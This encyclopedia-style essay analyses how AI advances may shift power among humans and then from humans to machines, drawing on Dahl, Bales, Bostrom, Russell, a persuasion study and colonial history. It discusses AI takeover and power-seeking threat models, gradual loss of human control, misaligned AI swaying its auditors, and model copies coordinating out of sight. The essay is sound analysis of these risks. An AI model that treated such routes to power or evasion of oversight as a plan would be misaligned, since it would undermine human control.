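# How advances in machine intelligence shift power, first among humans and then from humans to machines

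## The argument and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise needs human thought, such as translating a text, writing software, planning a campaign or picking out a target. Some of that work helps determine who wins wars, markets and elections. Philosophers, strategists and computer scientists have therefore asked how progress in AI affects the balance of power, meaning the distribution of power among actors at a given time.

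The argument has two steps. The first is that each large gain in machine capability changes who holds power among humans, because some governments, companies and groups can use the gain and others cannot, or cannot yet. The second is that power may then pass from humans to machines, as machines do more of the deciding and acting. It helps to consider the steps separately, because a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

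### The five premises

1. Cognitive capability (the ability to learn, reason, plan and persuade) is a source of power.
2. A leap in it reaches some actors earlier or more fully than others, or changes whose contribution the powerful need.
3. So it shifts power among humans.
4. As AI systems improve, machines exercise a growing share of strategic capability, which is the set of abilities that decide contests for power: military, economic, scientific, cyber, political and persuasive.
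5. Where humans lose effective control of that share, it becomes the machines' power.

Here, a leap is a gain in what AI systems can do large enough to change who can win such contests. Effective control is the ability to set a system's goals and to overrule, stop or replace it in time and without unacceptable losses.

The usual illustration of premise 1 is the gorillas. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes an imagined scene in which they regret having created humans. Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, and the argument depends mostly on premise 2. If a new capability reached every government, firm and household on the same day and helped each of them equally, there would be little reason to expect power to shift. Premise 2 has a second half because equal access alone would not prevent a shift. A government whose police and tax office run on software needs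 fewer policemen and clerks, no matter how many of its citizens have the same software.

Premise 4 is a forecast, so evidence can count for or against it. The change it predicts would break with the past. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, argues that new weapons from the stirrup to the atomic bomb changed the scale and style of war, but humans remained the only ones who decided and acted in it. Advanced AI may end that. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same distinction between human and AI actors. It argues that countries can expect some stability as long as the major actors are human, even if AI advises them, but that practically independent AI actors would replace the balance of power with an "uncharted disequilibrium". Premise 5 is partly a matter of definition, because it sets the point at which a capability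 that a machine exercises on someone's behalf stops being that person's power.

The shift among humans comes first in this argument mainly because existing institutions decide what the machines are for. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences that existed before computers. On that view, the most immediate concern is how bureaucracies and markets will use machine intelligence, and the machines themselves come second.

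The argument differs from a better-known one about AI that seeks power. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, starts from the premise that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Dung then argues that incentives and failures of coordination mean someone will build it if they can. Giving such systems the goals their designers intend is technically hard, so some may well have other goals. Since disempowering humanity would help with many of those goals, Dung concludes that the AI will try to do so. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review this kind of reasoning as the "Problem of Power-Seeking" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. The five premises above are weaker because they set no date and don't require any machine to seek power, since people can also lose effective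 control by ceasing to exercise it. They also cover the struggle among humans, which appears in Dung's premises only as a reason why someone will build such AI.

### Early statements

The expectation that machines will end up in charge dates back to at least 1863, when the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by daily giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves. He thought it was only a question of time before the machines held "the real supremacy over the world".

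In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing took up Butler's idea and expected the machines to take control at some stage. In another warning that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he added that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

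In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Human intelligence would then fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

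These statements treat humanity as one side and the machines as the other, and leave out what happens among humans in the meantime. Rival states do appear in an earlier essay, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join into one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He saw that where the machines were built would matter politically, but he went straight to premise 4 by leaving all the political decisions to the machines.

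### What power means

"Power" has several meanings, and an argument that switches between them can seem stronger than it is. In the broadest sense, power is the capacity to bring about outcomes, including through other people. Political scientists have mostly studied a narrower kind, power-over. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right, as they were going to do anyway, does not.

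Dahl then made the idea measurable. Let *w* be something A may do and *x* a response B may give. The amount of A's power is the difference that A's act makes to the probability of the response:

M = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about 1 chance in 100 of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely suggests the book, the chance stays at 1 in 100, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 and Dahl has no power over whether Jones reads it, at least by suggesting it. If he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

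Dahl also separated the amount of power from its base, its means and its scope. The base is what an actor can draw on, such as a president's veto, patronage or charm. The means are what the actor does with the base, such as threatening the veto, and the scope is the range of responses this can bring about. This matters for premise 1 because cognitive capability belongs to the base, which is inert until someone uses it. A powerful AI model sitting unused in a data centre changes nobody's behaviour, and a state with a weaker model may get more out of it than a state with a stronger one.

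Dahl confined the power relation between A and B to people, because he thought human relations gave scholars enough to study. But his measure does not depend on what A intends. He counts it as negative power when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming. Without the restriction to people, a machine could therefore hold power under Dahl's definition, but so could a thunderstorm that keeps everyone indoors. Who Rules America, a website on the study of power, quotes Max Weber's older, stricter definition alongside Dahl's. Weber defined power as the chance of people to realise "their own will" even against the resistance of others, so a machine with no will of its own cannot hold power in his sense, however much it affects people's lives.

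The sensible position is somewhere between the two. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales calls a system goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal. An AI agent that trades stocks may be goal-driven in this sense, unlike a thunderstorm. Bales reports an objection to this definition too, that perhaps nothing has goals unless it "gives a damn", which might require a body and a place in a social world. He thinks the objection should shift people's views somewhat but doesn't settle the matter, since systems without that kind of caring could still be goal-driven in the way that causes the worry.

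Bales uses "power" in other senses besides power-over. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and above all to build a good life. Money, computing hardware and energy supplies give people power-to because they help with almost any aim. Another sense is humanity's collective influence over where civilisation goes. Bales pairs each sense with a corresponding way of lacking power.

People suffer *domination* when someone holds illegitimate power over them. The definition includes "illegitimate" because power-over often harms nobody. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be strange to call those players disempowered. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he names one factor, whether the holder could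 use it against the interests of the people under it or without regard to those interests. On some accounts, people suffer domination even if the holder never acts, because the holder could.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of power-to. Incapacitated people can no longer get food and shelter, form social ties or build a meaningful life, even if nobody is giving them orders.

Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean that humanity as a species loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If a single dictator controlled those decisions, a human would still be making them. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, could therefore leave almost everyone dominated and many people incapacitated without disenfranchising humanity. Bales devised the three forms for AI takeover, where AI systems actively seize power from humans, but humans can also dominate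 and incapacitate each other. Domination and incapacitation can therefore result from premise 3 alone, while disenfranchisement requires premise 5.

### Absolute and relative gains

Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without humans losing it, because power-to differs from power-over. Power-over requires someone to dominate, so it always comes at someone's expense. One person's power-to can grow without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. The reasons people give for expecting AI systems to gain power are mostly reasons to expect power-to, because money and resources help with nearly any goal. Inferring from these reasons alone that humans will lose power confuses the two meanings of the word.

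An AI system might also incapacitate or disenfranchise people less directly, by gathering scarce resources and leaving less for them, or by using what it has gathered to gain power over them. Bales argues that a system has reason to control people only while it can use their labour or has something to fear from them, so it would have to be powerful enough to control them but not so powerful that it had no reason to. Even then, trade may serve it better than force. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement become more likely if the system's goals are so vast and open-ended that it always has a use for more resources or power. Bales finds the existing case for the most extreme assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

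The difference between the two kinds of gain also matters among humans. Suppose two rival states have strategic capabilities of 100 and 50. If a new technology doubles both, each state can do twice as much as before, but the ratio between them is still 2 to 1. If it doubles only the stronger state's capability, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, although the weaker state can still do everything it could before. If it doubles only the weaker state's capability, the two are level.

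A state's gains from AI can be absolute or relative to those of its rivals. A patient in the weaker state will care about absolute gains, because a better drug helps her regardless of who else has it, while the state's defence minister has to watch relative gains. Premise 3 is about relative gains, so figures on how much AI adds to a country's output or science are relevant only when compared with its rivals' figures.

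The gap between the two states can matter as well as the ratio. When both states' power doubles, the gap grows from 50 to 100. Suppose each unit of defence cancels one unit of attack, and a successful invasion needs 80 units to spare. The stronger state could not have invaded successfully before the doubling but can do so after it, even though the technology reached both sides equally. Measuring power on a single scale is also a simplification. Dahl asked whether he had more power than the New Haven police. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday examination, and the police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question had no answer, because nobody has a valid way to add up the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability.

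With that caution, the same arithmetic applies to humans and machines. Suppose the two states keep their combined 150 while AI systems outside anyone's effective control come to exercise another 150. No human can do less than before, but the human share of the total has fallen from all to half. Bales describes a similar case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He calls this disenfranchisement and admits that some people would not call it disempowerment.

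### Three channels

A leap in capability can move power in three ways, and they need not pull in the same direction.

One way to gain power from advances in machine intelligence is to have the capability first. An actor with a lead can do things that its rivals cannot yet counter, and the benefit lasts until diffusion (the spread of the technology and of the skill to use it) closes the gap. A lead's value depends on how long it lasts and what its holder can do in that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination.

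Power also shifts when those who hold it need other people less, because people have leverage over rulers and employers who depend on their work, taxes, service or consent. Butler's letter talks of slavery but is fairly cheerful about life under the machines, which would treat people kindly because they could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help. He saw that this comfort would last only as long as the machines depended on people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was less cheerful in 1948. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he compared automatic machinery to slave labour and warned that workers who accept the terms of competition with it accept the terms of slaves. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, expected that people would no longer have to work at all once machines designed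 better machines. People would by then have lost their leverage, and whether the result was Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it.

The remaining channel is delegation, which means giving a system the task of deciding or acting on someone's behalf. Delegation moves no power as long as the person can still step in. In a 1960 paper, Norbert Wiener explained how people could lose that ability without any rebellion by machines. Humans act so much more slowly than machines that their criticism of what a machine is doing may come long after it could have made a difference. If this happens in enough places, the result is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as machines replace them.

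Such a loss can be hard to see from outside. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces every new policy and whose top officials obey at once. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. If an AI system replaced the head of sales, the president might still be in charge, provided he could reject its proposals and sometimes did. If he could not reject them, he would only be announcing the system's decisions.

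The channels can also work against each other within a single state. Suppose the state that doubled from 100 to 200 while its rival stayed at 50 did so by handing most of its planning and operations to AI systems. If 120 of the 200 lies outside its government's effective control, the government commands only 80. That is less than the 100 it started with, and its lead over the rival government has shrunk from 2:1 to 1.6:1.

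## Whether intelligence gives power

The first premise, that cognitive capability is a source of power, could be true of species, groups or individuals. The evidence is strongest for species and weakest for individuals. Evidence about one level may not hold at another, and it isn't obvious which level applies to AI, since one system can run as thousands of copies.

### Humans and gorillas

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that intelligence gives a species power in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that studies the risks of advanced AI. Five million years ago, he writes, predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species had a weapon that beat all the others. Early humans had none of these weapons. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could not produce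 steel or get hot enough to melt it. Anyone judging them by their bodies would have thought it absurd that they would one day build nuclear weapons and alter DNA. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they say that an AI can do nothing interesting over the internet until someone builds it a robot body.

He also answers people who contrast intelligence with other sources of power. Some say that success at work takes charisma as well as intelligence, and he replies that charisma comes from the brain too. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that it took intelligence to invent guns. These are good replies to anyone who thinks of intelligence as skill at chess. But power in a confrontation depends more on who holds the gun than on where guns came from. Money is a harder case for him because, as he says, it exists only as long as people believe in it.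 A newcomer cannot get money by reasoning alone, because someone has to agree to pay it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short piece for the website Edge, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes, in a passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, that humans control other species because of their intelligence. This is the premise of his worry about AI, which he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. Russell's question, quoted in a Cato Institute review, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence.

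The comparison with gorillas supports the fairly strong claim that one species can lose all say over its future to another that is physically weaker and bears it no grudge. Humans cleared forests for their own reasons, and the gorillas could not stop them. In Bales's terms, humans disenfranchised the gorillas without planning to dominate them.

But brains only partly explain humans' power over other species. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of those 300,000 years, humans threatened the animals they hunted but did not decide the fate of every large species on Earth. Human brains have not changed nearly enough since then to explain the difference. Russell is right in *Human Compatible* (2019) that everything civilisation has to offer is the product of human intelligence, but it took a great many people a very long time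 to produce it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes how humans gained power over other species. Humans could think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and pass information down the generations far better than any other species. These abilities let them develop better technologies and, especially after the adoption of agriculture, live in larger and denser populations. More people had more ideas, the ideas spread more easily, and some people could specialise. One unarmed human would probably lose a fight with a gorilla despite having the better brain. Humans gained power over gorillas as a large population with tools and institutions such as rifles, chainsaws and land registries.

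If humans gained power through slow accumulation, a clever machine might have to wait for it too. But Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all human knowledge and skills. Such a system would start with the culture that humans took hundreds of generations to build, though without the land, bank accounts and offices that people already hold. Humans also design AI systems and can try to choose their goals, whereas the gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would want.

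Another objection is that minds cannot be ranked at all. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could then call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them. The reply works, but it leaves open which abilities give power. Russell also rejects a single scale for machines, since a search engine remembers very well and cannot plan at all, while the reverse is true of a chess program. A system could therefore surpass every human at mathematics or programming and still lack the abilities that win power.

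### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point, because his definition treated intelligence and power as the same thing and would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

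If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes, its link to power mostly disappears. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. In the real world, power comes more from the authority and trust needed to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him a lot of authority, without which his intelligence would not get him very far.

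Patel applies this to how companies now train AI. They make their systems better at specific tasks that customers pay for, such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks correlates strongly with power. He objects that people who imagine a system brilliant at science and technology assume it would also have political power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

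Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. A person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel's explanation is that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them as well as their own, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate on projects like space shuttles and semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire partly on their work. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and he thinks this is a better model than a single AI outthinking everyone.

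The national figures are weaker evidence than they look. Rich countries have better schools and better-fed children, which raise test scores, so some of the correlation probably runs from prosperity to IQ. Trevithick's case supports Patel better, and it also suggests who gains power from an invention, which Patel doesn't spell out. The power that came from steam went to the people who owned engines and mines, and to the state that taxed and defended them. If an AI system invents things for a company, the power may likewise go to the system's owner rather than to the system.

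The trouble over definitions predates Patel's essay. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* had already pointed out that "wealth" and "power" also describe an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and asked whether Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from them. Intelligence can be distinguished from power. For Russell, a machine is more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to serve its objectives, while power is the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want and do. A good poker player can play a terrible hand as well as anyone could and still lose. Intelligence is how well the player uses the cards, while power also depends on which cards the player has. By the time Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, he had nearly every advantage, so his record is little evidence of how well someone else would have done in the same office, although he needed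 some political skill to reach it.

Premise 1 is then no longer circular. It becomes the claim that an actor can bring about more if its cognitive capability rises while its resources and position stay the same. Patel's examples don't test this claim, because presidents and physicists differ in much more than their reasoning.

### What the replies establish

Patel's contrast between one person and a society may not carry over to AI. A commenter on Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that the number of copies of a model depends only on its operator's computing power. Thousands of copies, nearly identical except for their immediate context, could pursue shared goals in ways that humans would find hard to prevent or even detect. If so, a single system is already a group, and Jones's findings about nations may fit it better than his findings about individuals.

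However, Bostrom's account of human progress relies on people having different ideas and specialising in different skills, whereas copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The copies also run on hardware that somebody owns, and making more copies of an adviser doesn't give it the right to sign laws.

Another reply is that social skill is cognitive too, as Yudkowsky argued about charisma. The same reader argues that human societies have to combine abilities scattered among different people. A genius in physics may be an idiot about politics, and a politician may have little idea what physics would let him do with his authority. An AI trained on the right data could in principle understand both. Patel has already granted that this is possible, so he and his critic disagree mainly about whether AI systems are acquiring social skill, which researchers can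 test.

The third reply concerns statistics. Humans differ from each other far less in reasoning ability than they do in wealth or authority, and when one factor varies little, it cannot explain much of the variation in the result, however important it is. As a rough illustration, suppose an actor's power is

P = c × r

where *c* is cognitive capability and *r* is everything the actor can direct with it, such as staff, money and machines. A president with a capability of 1 and resources of 1,000,000 has a power of 1,000,000. A physicist twice as capable, with resources of 10, has a power of 20. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that intelligence is useless, and yet doubling either one's capability would double their power.

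A machine with a capability of 1,000 and the physicist's resources has a power of 10,000, which is 500 times the physicist's but only a hundredth of the president's. With no resources, it has no power. If the president puts it to work for the government and the government can use all of its capability, the power becomes 1,000,000,000, which counts as the president's for as long as he keeps effective control.

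The formula overstates the value of intelligence in some cases. A ruler whom everyone already obeys may gain little from being twice as clever, and no amount of reasoning will predict a coin toss. In other cases the formula may understate it, because a capable actor can use its capability to acquire resources. The statistical reply therefore removes a reason to think intelligence is unimportant, but it does not prove that much more intelligence would matter much more. Human data cannot settle that question, because no human has ever been a thousand times as capable as another. The only large differences on record are between species, where culture and population size also affect the outcome.

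### Persuasion, measured

Persuasion is a good place to look for evidence, because it is both a cognitive skill and a way of getting people to do things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers registered their plans in advance and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the work.

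In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Participants were randomly assigned to a human or an AI model and were not told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included online workers chosen at random, the best performers from an earlier tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

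The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on average, in points on the 100-point scale relative to the non-political chat, and how many points further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
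| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also limited the AI, which normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, against the debaters' 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it was held to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

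This suggests that the advantage came from volume. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a constrained one made about 12. Across the 13 groups and conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation among 13 averages, so it can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The slowdown is better evidence, although it changed length and speed together. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor than the total, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. An AI doesn't need deep insight into human nature to win under these conditions, and a debater who could type several hundred words a second might do just as well.

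The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person compared with the non-political chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

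This is a kind of power by Dahl's measure, which counts the difference an act makes to what someone else does. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the groups who talked to humans. But the scope of this power was small. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger for a quarter of an hour, and £1 is a small sum to give away. In a September 2026 follow-up that the researchers had not registered in advance, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

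Unlike persuasion, authority applies even to people who disagree with it. A tax office can demand payment without spending 14 minutes persuading each taxpayer, and a minister's signature has the same legal force ten months later. To match that by persuasion alone, an AI would need repeated access to a very large number of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that verification systems on messaging and other platforms may prevent this. The AI would also have to compete with friends, colleagues and doctors whom people already trust, whereas the experiments tested only strangers.

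A shorter route is to persuade the few people who already hold authority. The researchers mention that AI systems with the wrong goals could sway the humans who audit them. The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this. The AI's lead was smaller, but still present, among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). No participant was making a decision they were responsible for, so a general or a judge might respond differently.

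The researchers also told the AI which stance or charity to argue for, so they directed whatever influence it had. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could strengthen rich campaigns and governments, or the companies that build the models and can decide what the models argue for. They also think cheap access could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

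### What capability needs beside it

Premise 1 survives in a more limited form: cognitive capability gives an actor power if the actor also has access, resources, legitimacy and time.

Access is the ability to reach the people or machines an actor wants to influence. Even a highly persuasive AI changes no votes if nobody reads its messages. Carrying out a plan also takes resources, which for an AI system start with the computing power it runs on. Legitimacy is other people's acceptance that an actor has the right to decide, which Patel's physicists lack. Force can partly replace legitimacy, but it usually requires soldiers and police who accept someone's right to command them. Time matters because factories take years to build, trust takes a while to earn, and rivals may catch up in the meantime.

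A sufficiently capable actor can obtain some of these for itself, by earning money and persuading people to give it access. Legitimacy is probably the hardest to get, but an AI system may not need its own, because it can work under someone else's, as a civil servant does when drafting decisions for a minister to sign. Patel's automated firms fit this version of the premise well. A company already has a bank account, customers, contracts and a legal right to trade, so better reasoning can start to produce gains without anyone seizing anything.

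## How technology has shifted power between states and peoples

The argument's second premise is that a leap in capability reaches some actors earlier or more fully than others. AI is too new to show how a head start affects power over decades, but factories, machine guns and atomic bombs have been around long enough to show this. Each gave a few states a lead over everyone else. Some of those leads lasted a century, while the lead in atomic bombs lasted four years, and each produced power only in combination with other factors.

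### Factories

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing at various dates. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) reproduces his figures for India and China. A textbook table, Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, has matching figures for both countries and adds Britain and its later rivals.

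| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

China and India made more than half of the world's manufactures in 1750. By 1880 they made about 15% between them, and Britain, with a small fraction of their population, made almost 23%.

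A country's share can fall just because others grow faster, but Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head suggests that India and China also declined in absolute terms. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, Britain stood at 10 in 1750, China at 8 and India at 7. By 1880 Britain had reached 87, while China had fallen to 4 and India to 2. Britain went from about 1.4 times as industrialised per head as India to more than 40 times. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints the index with a warning that the data are far from perfect.

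India's share began to fall before Britain had factories, which date from about the 1780s. Indian textiles made up about 38% of the West African trade in the 1730s but 22% in the 1780s, when most British cloth was still made in cottages. Clingingsmith and Williamson blame the collapse of the Mughal empire, which had given most of the subcontinent political unity and internal peace. As the empire broke up, tax collectors took half the crop or more, and wars and internal tolls restricted trade between regions. Farming became less productive and grain more expensive. Spinners and weavers lived close to subsistence, so their wages had to rise with the price of grain, and Indian cloth lost its cost advantage.

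The evidence on wages is thin, because the Indian series has figures for only six years between 1637 and 1850 and fills the gaps with straight lines. Most of the year-to-year movement in the comparison therefore comes from prices. Bairoch's figures also put most of the decline after 1830. India's share of world manufacturing fell by 6.9 percentage points between 1750 and 1830, and by another 14.8 points in the next fifty years, when large amounts of cheap factory cloth were entering its home market. Clingingsmith and Williamson accept both causes and think they reinforced each other, which seems right.

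Britain also needed political control to get the most out of its factories, and it had gained some of that control before it had many factories. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, took over Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. A century later, Britain decided India's trade policy, so India could not protect its industry from British competition. Indian tariffs averaged about 3% in 1885, compared with about 30% in the United States and Latin America. Indian nationalists later argued that their country could have built its own mills behind a tariff. Their claim cannot be tested, but the United States did industrialise behind tariffs.

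China was never a colony in that way, but its case shows that a country's share of world output is a poor measure of its power. In 1830 China made almost 30% of the world's manufactures, far more than Britain. It then lost the Opium War of 1839–42 to a British expedition that had come halfway around the world. Millions of Chinese households produced an enormous output by spinning and weaving, but the government in Beijing couldn't convert that capacity into warships.

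Britain led other industrial states for about a century. The United States had a larger share of world manufacturing by 1900, and by 1913 it also manufactured more per person, with an index of 126 to Britain's 115. Poorer countries took much longer to start catching up. The economist Agustín Bénétrix and his colleagues found that less industrialised countries tended to grow faster than the leaders only between 1920 and 1990, and that industry spread fastest among them from 1950 to 1973. By then most of the colonies among them had won independence or were about to.

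### Gunboats, quinine and machine guns

For most of the time that Europeans traded with Africa, they rarely went far inland. The historian Daniel Headrick explained in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) how a series of inventions changed that. Steamboats could carry guns upriver against the current, as the iron steamer *Nemesis* did near Canton, China, in 1841. Quinine protected Europeans from malaria, which had killed them in West Africa faster than any army. Most of the Europeans on an 1832 expedition up the Niger died, but the crew of an 1854 expedition took quinine every day and all came back. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then let small forces defeat much larger ones.

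Headrick also argued that Europeans had long wanted African land and trade, and that the new tools made taking them cheap enough to be worth trying. John Morris, a US Army officer and historian, gives a similar list of tools in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adding the railway, the telegraph and smokeless powder.

The standard example is the Battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan on 2 September 1898. Perhaps 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s, attacked General Herbert Kitchener's army of about 25,000 across open ground. By most estimates at least 10,000 of the attackers died, and thousands more were wounded. Kitchener's army had about 400 wounded and 50 killed, roughly one death for every 200 among the Mahdists.

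Machine guns were only partly responsible for this. Kitchener also had artillery, gunboats on the Nile, and a supply railway his engineers had laid across the desert. The campaign had taken more than two years to reach Omdurman, and about two-thirds of his army was Egyptian or Sudanese.

The technology also stopped being an advantage once the other side had it. In 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian one. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, some of them Italian, and he had several times as many men. Rifles are much easier to buy than to make, which European governments understood when they agreed in 1890 to restrict the sale of firearms across much of Africa.

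### Cortés and his allies

The gap in weapons at Omdurman was enormous, but Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a much smaller one can be enough for conquest. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says he is not a historian, draws his cases from the early 16th century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and went looking for an empire of several million people. Two years later he had conquered its capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, while it was suffering from a plague and a civil war. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and against some enemies who had more cannons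 than he did.

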